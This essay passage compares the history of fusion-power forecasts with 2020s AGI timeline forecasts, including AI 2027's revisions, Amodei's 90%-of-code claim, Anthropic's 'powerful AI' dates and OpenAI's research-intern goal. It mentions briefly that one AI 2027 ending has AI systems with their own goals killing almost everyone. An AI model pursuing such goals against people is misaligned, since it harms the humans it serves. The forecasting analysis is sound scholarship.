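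Bhabha's expected wait shrank as the years passed, so the joke does not apply to him. His forecast still missed its 1975 deadline. He had said that his method would solve the world's energy problems for ever, and Time understood him to mean fusion electricity, so the small amounts of fusion energy that laboratory devices had released by then would be a weak defence. Bhabha died in 1966 and never had to explain the miss.

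### Whether the wait has stayed the same

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) used 45 articles and reports from 1986 to 2022 to test the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. They recorded how many years away each source put fusion, separating the first demonstration plant to supply the grid from the first commercial plant. The predicted wait would stay the same over time if the joke were true, and would shrink by a year every year if everyone had kept to one date.

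The straight lines they fitted fell between these extremes. The wait shrank by about 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one. Neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change (p = 0.21 and 0.17), so the lines don't refute the joke, although the three researchers declared it wrong "technically speaking". Curves fitted the data better. For a demonstration plant, the curve gives these waits, if "now" in the study means 2022:

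| Year | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The predicted date for fusion power receded by almost two years per year in the first decade and by one year per year in the second, then stopped receding.

Part of this pattern may come from the joke itself. The researchers searched for phrases such as "years away", and at least twelve of their quotations only repeat the joke. The figure in the joke was fifty years in the examples from 1996 to 2011, forty in 2014 and 2015, and thirty from 2018 onwards. Eleven of the twelve count as forecasts of commercial power, so the curve for commercial plants partly reflects which version of the joke was popular. The curve for demonstration plants is more reliable, but the researchers acknowledge that their search was not systematic.

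Official plans provide a check because planners meant their dates seriously. One is the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Dean, who chaired the planning committee for that document, describes two later American targets in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). The last three rows come from the collection by Takeda and colleagues.

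| Year | Who gave the date | Milestone | Date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | Controlled fusion energy | 1975 | 20 years |
| 1976 | ERDA's reference case | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | 22 years |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration plant | About 2000 | 20 years |
| About 1990 | US advisory panel | Demonstration plant | 2025 | 35 years |
| 2012 | European roadmap | Fusion electricity | 2050 | 38 years |
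| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant | 2040 | 19 years |
| 2022 | Backers of a British plant | Electricity-generating plant | 2040 | 18 years |

The average wait is about 25 years, so the figure in the joke is roughly right. But the joke implies that the wait stayed constant, when it nearly doubled and then halved again.

A physicist with sixty years in the field gives another version of the thirty-year joke in Physics Today. He writes that when the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was ten years away, and when they were thirty years old, it was thirty years away. He means this as a complaint, but Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the same forecasts for someone who knows only that fusion hasn't arrived. American funding began in 1951, according to IFP, so the formula would give a median wait of 75 years in 2026. Anyone who now predicts twenty years needs good evidence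 about the technology itself. The same physicist recalls that people used to tell the joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

### The 1976 plan and the missing money

ERDA's planners wrote that others would decide how much fusion mattered and how much to spend on it, so they set out five levels of effort, called "Logics", instead of giving a single date.

| Logic | Effort | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
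|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | Not given |
| II | Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly saved nothing overall, because the laboratories would need money for more years.

The actual budgets fell well short of the plan. For 1986, the plan required $794 million under Logic III and $506 million under Logic II. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, put that year's fusion budget at $361.5 million, and adjusting for inflation since 1978 would make the shortfall larger. For 1996, Logic II required $571 million. Congress provided $244 million in 1996 dollars, which were worth much less than the plan's. The physicist Steven Cowley, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's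 *Can Nuclear Fusion Put the Brakes on Climate Change?*, called the spending close to "the maximum amount you could spend in order to never get there".

Missed dates don't explain the shortfall well. Congress passed a law in 1980 for a twenty-year, $20 billion programme, but never carried it out. Dean links this to the end of the energy crisis and the arrival of the Reagan administration. Conn (1999) argues more generally in *Reflections on Fusion's History* that outside events caused all the major rises and falls in support. Support began to decline when ERDA's reference date was still almost two decades away, much as AI funding became scarcer before the founders' most famous forecasts had expired.

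Logic III's date of 1998 depended on funding that never came, so the forecast was not tested. The planners had published this condition in advance, with a sum for every year, which makes it a much better excuse than most of those Tetlock heard. But the forecast can't be counted as correct either, because nobody knows whether a fully funded programme would have built the reactor by 1998. ERDA itself expected that a decision in 1979 to wait for better results could delay the reactor until 2004. The United States also accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort in 1976, and the other two thirds didn't produce a reactor. Of the plan's branches, only Logic I came close to what happened, but its forecast that a reactor "might never be built" was easy to get right.

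To estimate when fusion would arrive, a reader also needed to know how likely the funding was. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Congress would fund Logic III and, if it did, a 60% chance that the reactor would work by 1998 (both numbers are invented). If the reactor had no chance without the money, the overall chance of having one by 1998 was 12%. People who quoted the date without the funding condition were making a much bolder forecast than the planners had.

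In about 1990, an advisory panel recommended 2025 as the target for a demonstration fusion plant, assuming that the budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. In April 1993 the Energy Department was still promising that plant by 2025 and a commercial one by about 2040, but it requested only $347.6 million, according to AIP's *Department of Energy FY94 Budget* (1993). Because the department knew its own budget when it repeated the 2025 date, lack of money is a weaker excuse for the date that passed at the end of 2025. After the cuts of 1996, its advisers drew up a programme with no target date.

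### Progress behind the missed dates

Physicists can measure how far they are from a working fusion reactor using the triple product and energy gain. The triple product multiplies the fuel's density, its temperature and the time for which it holds its heat. Energy gain is the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) compiled results for both in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. The next table gives the triple product as a multiple of the 1969 result from T-3, a Soviet tokamak (a device that holds the fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field).

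| Machine | Year | Triple product (T-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ZETA | 1957 | 0.045 |
| T-3 | 1969 | 1 |
| Alcator C | 1984 | 6,000 |
| TFTR | 1995 | 39,500 |
| ITER | 2039 (projected) | 370,000 |

From 1969 to 1995 the record doubled about every twenty months. Bhabha's date passed early in that period, and anyone who concluded from the miss that the field was stuck would have been wrong. No tokamak has beaten the 1995 record since. A forecaster who extended the trend in 1995 would have expected ITER's level by about 2000, but reaching it required a larger machine, and Congress closed TFTR, the American record-holder, without funding a successor.

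The triple product is also an imperfect guide, because extra heat can't make up for low density or a short holding time. TFTR set its record at about 500 million degrees, hotter than is ideal for a reactor. Its European counterpart, JET, achieved a higher energy gain in 1997 with a lower triple product.

The National Ignition Facility in California uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel. In 2004 Dean reported that it aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010. The laboratory missed a later goal of 2012, but on 5 December 2022 it produced 1.5 times as much fusion energy as the lasers delivered to the target, and by April 2025 it had reached 4.13 times. A forecaster who said in 2012 that only the date was wrong would have been correct, and a listener who demanded measurements could have followed the laboratory's progress. Gilinsky (2024) objects that publicity for the result leaves out the energy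 needed to power the lasers. A power station would have to supply that energy too, so ignition did not mean that fusion electricity was close.

Tight budgets don't explain all of fusion's delays. Governments funded ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, and it has still fallen behind schedule. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to start the machine in 2016, and they later moved that date to 2025. In 2020 they planned experiments with the full deuterium-tritium fuel for 2035 at the earliest. Those experiments are now planned for 2039.

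Private companies give earlier dates. In 2022 three out of four expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s, according to an industry survey that Takeda and colleagues cite. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems once aimed to start its SPARC tokamak in 2025, but Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027. Helion, also American, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with 50 megawatts of fusion electricity by 2028. As of late 2026, neither the 2027 date nor the 2028 date had arrived. Helion's will be the clearer test because it requires delivering electricity to a customer.

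### What carries over to AGI

In one online exchange about the joke that fusion power is always decades away, someone replied that the decay of a promethium-145 atom is also always 25 years away. This is true of a process with a constant, known rate. Another participant answered that physicists expect this of an atom, but should worry if they had predicted a fixed date and kept postponing it without changing their theory. Fusion planners are in the second situation because their plans listed machines to build in order, but they could at least name the ones nobody had built. An AGI forecaster who keeps moving a date should be able to name something equally specific.

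Fusion milestones are more clearly defined than AGI. A 1997 National Academies report defined ignition as getting more energy out of fusion than the laser puts in. NIF met a looser physical criterion in August 2021 but took another sixteen months to meet the report's. False claims about fusion are also easier to expose. According to Inference, Argentina's president Juan Perón announced controlled fusion in 1951 and cancelled the programme a year later, after the results turned out to be fraudulent. No such measurement exists to settle whether AGI has arrived, so a missed AGI date will be harder to recognise than the fusion comparison suggests.

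The distance to the goal is harder to measure for AGI than for fusion. ITER's designers know that they need roughly nine times the record triple product. AI researchers have many test scores but no theory for deciding which score amounts to AGI, so they could be closer than they think, or further away. A fusion forecaster can therefore give more weight to the remaining gap than to the long history of missed dates, while an AGI forecaster has less evidence to use in place of that history.

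The comparison is also misleading in the other direction, because fusion depended on public money. Fusion researchers had to persuade a few governments to pay for decades of work before anyone could sell electricity from it. AI companies can sell systems that fall far short of AGI and use the income to build better ones, so missing an AGI date need not cut off their funding. They also can't easily blame a missed date on a lack of money, as fusion researchers have. But progress in tokamak performance stalled when the next machine became too expensive for its sponsors, and the same could happen to any AI trend that depends on ever larger computers.

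Fusion researchers also get feedback slowly. ERDA's reference plan had three large tokamaks opening in 1985, 1991 and 1998, each building on the one before, so a wrong assumption could go uncorrected for six or seven years. AI developers train new systems several times a year and soon find out what those systems can do. AGI forecasters therefore have less reason to leave a bad date unrevised for a decade, and the pace at which fusion's date moved is a poor guide to how fast their dates should move.

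The joke also fits recent AGI forecasts badly because the predicted wait has changed. In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, it more than halved between 2016 and 2024, though those forecasts may still be wrong.

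## Forecasts of AGI made in the 2020s

Forecasters in the 2020s mostly publish online, so their revisions are easier to track than Simon's or Minsky's. Most of their dates for AGI are still in the future, but the dates for some of their shorter-term predictions have passed. Several forecasters have already moved their AGI dates more than once.

| Who, and when | Claim | Date | Position in late 2026 | Response |
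|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | By April 2026 | Lapsed | Apparently a quiet revision |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI that does an AI researcher's work | By the end of 2027 | Not yet due | None needed yet |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | By September 2025 | Lapsed | Redefinition, partly withdrawn |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due | Looks like a quiet revision |
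| Kokotajlo, April 2025 | AGI | 2028 (median) | Not yet due | Open revisions, first later and then earlier |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | By September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal | None needed |

### The AI 2027 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster when he founded the AI Futures Project. In 2021 he had published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the coming years. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, claims that someone who missed the story's publication date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander is not an independent judge, because he helped write *AI 2027*. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 story, and he left in a public dispute in 2024.

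*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows an invented company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become far more capable than people before the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI systems kill almost everyone. Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wrote what they thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details they knew to be unlikely. For example, he gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI systems would have the particular goals they have in the story. A long story built this way will almost certainly be wrong somewhere, so scoring its predictions separately is fairer than asking whether the whole story came true.

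AI 2027 was named after the year its authors considered most likely. Their medians were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Two versions of the group's mathematical model gave 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs better than the best engineers. Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, because he allowed for the model being wrong or incomplete. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

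### Later dates, and the quarrel over them

The next table comes from a history that the AI Futures Project published of its own forecasts in January 2026. The April 2026 entries are the previous dates minus a year and a half, because the group said both AGI dates had moved earlier by that much.

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
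| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that his date had already been later than 2027 when the scenario was published, and that it was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". This was an open revision, since he gave the old date, the new date and a reason. Lifland moved his date in July because the group had corrected its model and there was evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down.

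From April 2025 to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved later by about two and a half years. If he had been unsure of the rate of progress and had learned only that nine months had passed without AGI, his median should have moved by about a year and a half. The remaining year must reflect evidence that progress was slower than he had thought, which is the reason he gave.

Several newspapers reported a larger change. The group accused the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* of confusing its mode with its medians. Measuring from 2027 instead of 2028 makes the delay look a year longer. The group also objected that some papers implied it had been confident of 2027, and that some attributed to Kokotajlo a date calculated on the group's website from Lifland's assumptions.

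These complaints about the size of the delay are justified, but the *Guardian*'s headline correctly reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline. The group accepted part of the blame, because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new mode. It added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first.

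Critics treated the year in the title as the prediction. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, announced the news under the title *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was angry at having been misled. The critics' reading is understandable, because a group that names a scenario after a year can expect most people to remember the year and forget the probabilities. In August 2026, Lifland himself said that "we could debate" whether "most likely" had meant the median or the mode.

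Marcus also overstated what the revision implied. He wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term", which ends in January 2029. Kokotajlo's new median of about 2030 meant that AGI was more likely than not to come after that term, but left a substantial chance of it coming earlier. Marcus had better support for saying that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, though that agreement lasted only until the following April.

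### How the authors graded their own predictions

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario has a measure reaching some level in ten months and it takes fifteen, the pace is ten fifteenths, or 67%. Across all the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025, the group put the pace at roughly 65%.

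The pace figure distinguishes a scenario that is unfolding slowly from one that is wrong about the direction of events, whereas a count of hits and misses would mark every late event as a failure. The pace also gives new dates for the group's main milestone, which is now an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. According to the AI Futures Project, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75% and in early 2028 at a pace of 60%. Both dates imply that the scenario had it arriving about 20 months after publication (20 / 0.75 ≈ 27 months and 20 / 0.6 ≈ 33 months).

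The measure of "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up the work of software developers at AI companies, shows a weakness of this method. The AI Futures Project later decided that the scenario's estimate of uplift for early 2025 had been too high, because a study by METR, which tests AI systems, had found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By late 2025, the group's estimate had only reached about the level from which the scenario started. The measure therefore showed no progress, although AI tools had improved a good deal from their true starting point. Including it lowers the average pace mainly because the scenario's starting estimate was too high.

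In August 2026 the group repeated the exercise and put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. Progress had probably sped up, but the new estimate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the group had dropped its oldest predictions and split its estimate of uplift in two. At the new pace, the automated coder would arrive between about February and September 2027.

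The group also graded predictions that it couldn't express as numbers. It thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. It called the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss, since China's government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects or made acquiring computing power a high priority. It admitted that real AI companies were less secure than the fictional one. Its largest quantitative error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The group suspects that it chose a bad survey. Tetlock's experts also tended to blame the test, but the group still counted the result as an error.

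Forecasters who grade their own predictions can judge them generously, as Kurzweil could when he gave himself 86%. The AI Futures Project also graded itself, but it published its estimates in a spreadsheet and reported a pace below 100%, which meant that events were moving more slowly than its scenario had predicted.

### Earlier dates again

In the spring, the predicted dates began to move earlier instead of later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. Both men had thought this length doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half.

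Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete with 80% success, from three years of a person's work to one year, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it triples in about six months, so roughly a third of his revision came from a changed judgement about what the milestone requires. He said so openly, and the judgement may be right, but the test results don't establish it.

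These dates have moved both later and earlier, as a good forecaster's should over time. But Kokotajlo reversed more than half of the delay he had added to his AGI date since publication within three months, which suggests that he may have given too much weight to recent news at least once.

In August 2026 the group added two methods that don't depend on METR's measurements. One extends the growth in AI companies' revenue, and the other extends the growth in uplift. In its simplest form, the uplift method takes the extra speed that AI gives programmers and assumes that this extra speed keeps doubling at a steady rate. If u is the present uplift, U the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d the doubling time, the wait is:

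wait = d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the gain over their unaided speed doubled every five months. That gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

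The forecast date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. Kokotajlo thought the present uplift could be as low as 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study. At that figure, the extra speed must grow from 0.04 to 19, which lengthens the wait to about 44 months and puts the date in 2030. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to late 2027.

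All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people estimated the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, although Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift method before he chose his.

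From August 2026, the group's forecasts explicitly assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown by governments. Earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, though the group admits it hadn't thought much about it. If a government now restricts AI development and the automated coder doesn't appear by 2028, the new forecast will go untested, like ERDA's dates for a fusion programme that Congress never funded. The older forecasts should count as misses, because they implied that they had allowed for government delays.

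On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The words "after all" refer to the group's earlier retreat from that year. Neither this revision nor the one in late 2025 is evidence of what will happen in 2027, and anyone who took the earlier one as proof that the scenario would not happen now has to explain the later one too.

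### Musk's dates and Amodei's 90%

Elon Musk also leads an AI company, xAI, and his dates for AGI resemble the ones he gave for self-driving cars. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI smarter than the smartest human would probably arrive in 2025, and within two years. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by the end of 2027. This looks like a quiet revision, since the wait was again one to two years and he apparently didn't mention the earlier forecast. By April 2026, when the original two years ended, AI systems could outperform most people on many tests, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from that June, still reports large gaps in its models' judgement about which goals to pursue.

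In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The deadline for the 90% was therefore September 2025.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant all the software in the world, he was badly wrong. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to assess the prediction, and the answer began "Grade: F". It cited surveys suggesting that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary is poor evidence, but the surveys would have to be wrong by a very large margin for the forecast to have been right.

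Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, considered a more charitable reading, in which Amodei meant only Anthropic's own code. His article *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concludes that the prediction failed on this reading too. Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was higher if one also counted single-use scripts.

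About seven months after making the prediction, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly". He had narrowed the milestone twice, from "the code" to code at certain companies, and then to code on many of Anthropic's teams. Journalists reported his first answer, although the second was closer to the truth.

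Greenblatt also worked out how much the missed prediction should count against Amodei. He assumed Amodei had given it about a 65% chance of coming true by the deadline, and estimated that his own doubt had earned him "a little over 1 bit" of credit. One bit means that the outcome was twice as likely under one forecast as under the other, so a listener who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Greenblatt by a little more than two to one. That is a modest penalty, and Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei hadn't simply admitted he was wrong.

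Amodei was right that AI would write more of the code. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that the head of Anthropic's programming tool said in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had claimed 90% or more because they included scripts and experimental code, and the stricter count misses some of Claude's work.

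The deadline had passed eight months earlier. It would have been reasonable to argue that the forecast was wrong only about timing, since the figure was still rising and anyone could see by how much. Greenblatt had guessed that the milestone would take 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6. After 14 months, the strict figure was close to 90% but had perhaps not reached it.

### Anthropic's date for "powerful AI"

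Anthropic avoids the term AGI and uses "powerful AI", which it defines as AI whose intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Such AI should also be able to work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies at many times human speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He and the company have stated in several ways when they expect it to arrive.

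| When | Wording | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Amodei's essay | Could come "as early as 2026", or take much longer | 2026 is possible |
| January 2025, Amodei | "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" | More likely than not by the end of 2027 |
| March 2025, Anthropic's submission to the US government | Could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Late 2026 is possible |
| March 2025, Anthropic's post about the submission | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | More likely than not by early 2027 |
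| February 2026, Amodei | "50-50" in one to three years | An even chance between early 2027 and early 2029 |
| June 2026, Amodei | Likely if present trends hold "for only a year or two longer" | Mid-2027 to mid-2028, with a condition |

Lockwood records the wording of the January 2025 forecast, which was about AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things. The strongest statement is in the March 2025 post, which cites the October 2024 essay as its source, but the essay was much more cautious.

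Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make this statement testable. Greenblatt inferred from Anthropic's description that powerful AI could do almost all AI research without human help, almost all the scientific research that people can do remotely, and the great majority of remote office jobs. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would consider the prediction clearly false. He thinks the claim about AI research will be the easiest to settle, at least for people inside the companies. In late 2025, he gave about a 6% chance that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027.

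He based this mainly on METR's trend, which implied that by the end of 2026 AI systems would complete 16-hour programming tasks about half the time. That is far short of automating a research laboratory, and he expected real work inside a company to be harder than METR's tests. He took seriously the objection that AI had gone from almost useless to decent at such work in about a year and a half, so another year and a half might be enough. The objection made him less certain of the trend, but he still thought automating the last few skills would take time.

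Greenblatt also worked backwards from March 2027 to estimate what should happen before then. He compressed the events of *AI 2027* into about 60% of the time. On that timetable, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September. His own forecast was that they would be about 1.75 times as fast by December 2026.

Progress has been somewhere between the two. By August 2026 his estimate for AI research work as a whole was 1.7 times, and Kokotajlo's for programming alone was 2 times, so Greenblatt's forecast for December had more or less come true four months early. METR had also found by June that Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, half a year ahead of the trend he had used. But engineers were working at far less than five times their old speed. The median estimate among Anthropic's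 staff in March was higher, at four times what they would produce without AI, though the company thought the true figure was lower.

He had said in advance that in this case he would expect powerful AI sooner than before, and that Anthropic should probably expect it later. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project made the same kind of commitment. Such commitments stop both sides from claiming afterwards that an intermediate result supports them.

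Anthropic's recent statements put the date later. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". IANS's *AI may reshape global power before 2030* reports that in the same interview he gave odds of 50-50 in one to three years and 90% within ten. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had quoted him as expecting that AI might be "more capable than everyone in only 1–2 years". The wording in the last row of the table comes from Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). None of these passages mentions the March 2025 date, so the change looks like an unacknowledged revision.

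The company's own article of June 2026 gives no year for AI that can design its own successor, and its timeline lists the date for that stage as "20XX?". The article says that AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks, if the present trend holds. This prediction is useful because METR or someone else can test it, but such systems would be far short of a country of geniuses.

Amodei has also called for slower AI development. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that his company was nevertheless developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. If the claim is accurate, a slowdown at Anthropic would not explain a missed date in 2027.

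### A goal that OpenAI says it met

In October 2025 OpenAI announced two internal goals: an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". He presented them as the basis of the company's plans, so they are something between a forecast and a target. This matters because a company can work harder to meet a target and can decide what counts as meeting it.

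On 6 September 2026, OpenAI declared in a post called *Research acceleration* that it had met the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. By its own measurements, OpenAI's AI could now do this.

The claim may be true, and self-reporting alone is not a reason to dismiss it, but OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and announced that the goal had been met. Whether it was met depends largely on how much help counts as directing the work, since human interns need help too. If OpenAI wrote down before testing how much help was allowed, it should publish that document. The goal for 2028 will be harder to settle in this way, since an automated researcher shouldn't need regular help.

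### Scorecards and plain admissions

Some forecasters avoid long waits by predicting one year at a time. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. From 2018 to 2025 it made 69 predictions, of which it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Comparing its 48% success rate with Kurzweil's 86% reveals little about who forecasts better, because the report can choose how bold to be and gives no probabilities in this tally. A better sign of good forecasting is that the report is willing to mark a third of its own predictions as wrong.

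Outsiders have graded other forecasts. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted AGI by 2027, meaning AI that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A scorecard posted two years later leaves that prediction open because 18 months remained. It marks him wrong for expecting secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind. Despite favourable headlines about AI companies' revenue, the grader did not count his revenue forecast as a success, because revenue was well below what Aschenbrenner had predicted.

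Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which people predicted AI test scores a year ahead. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, for example on FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems. The article nevertheless argues that overestimating one year's progress shouldn't lead forecasters as a group to change their views much. It also points out that people can agree about test scores and disagree about AGI. Someone may expect AI to do very well on tests and still think AGI is far away because she doubts that the tests measure what matters. One year of scores can't change her mind, so testing her view requires a forecast about something she accepts as a sign of AGI.

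Plain admissions of error are easier to find among individual forecasters than among company leaders, and some are about progress that came faster than expected. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on two standard tests, one of competition mathematics and one of exam questions in many subjects. He moved his median for AGI from 2060 to about 2050, long before any of his dates had passed.

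A commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then replied to himself that this "isn't that accurate about my current views". After checking his numbers, he found he was close to Lifland on both milestones, and he admitted that his views weren't very stable.

Lifland later compiled a history of his own forecasts. By January 2024 his median had moved to 2038, and he wrote that he had forgotten exactly why, though he guessed that GPT-4 had something to do with it. Because he had a written record of the dates, he couldn't misremember his predictions the way Tetlock's experts had, but he hadn't always written down his reasons.

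## Changing the definition of the milestone

Dario Amodei narrowed his forecast about AI-written code when he defended it after the date had passed. Sceptics can also change a definition, by raising the standard once a machine has met it. A reader can detect either change by comparing the definition a person put in writing before the result with what that person says afterwards.

### What AGI was supposed to mean

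| Year | Whose definition | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | An early text on international security | AI that rivals the human brain and is usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| 2023 | Google DeepMind | Five levels, the lowest of which matches unskilled people |
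| 2026 | ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI | A system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can |

The first three definitions come from a comparison by METR. A system that did most office work superbly but took years to learn a new board game might meet OpenAI's definition and fail ARC Prize's. So two people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if neither has changed their definition.

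In 2026 Chen and three colleagues argued in the journal Nature that AI already has human-level intelligence, partly because it can pass the Turing test. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse them of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar environments, and that people later weakened it to mean high test scores or economically useful work. The history doesn't fully support them, because the 1997 definition was already based on whether AI could do work that needs human intelligence. That was ten years before the formal definition they cite. Their argument that a system can pass a test without being flexible is stronger.

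### AGI as a contract term

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which gave both companies a financial interest in how AGI was defined. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the agreement's successive terms.

| Date | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the charter's definition | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
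| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | The same |
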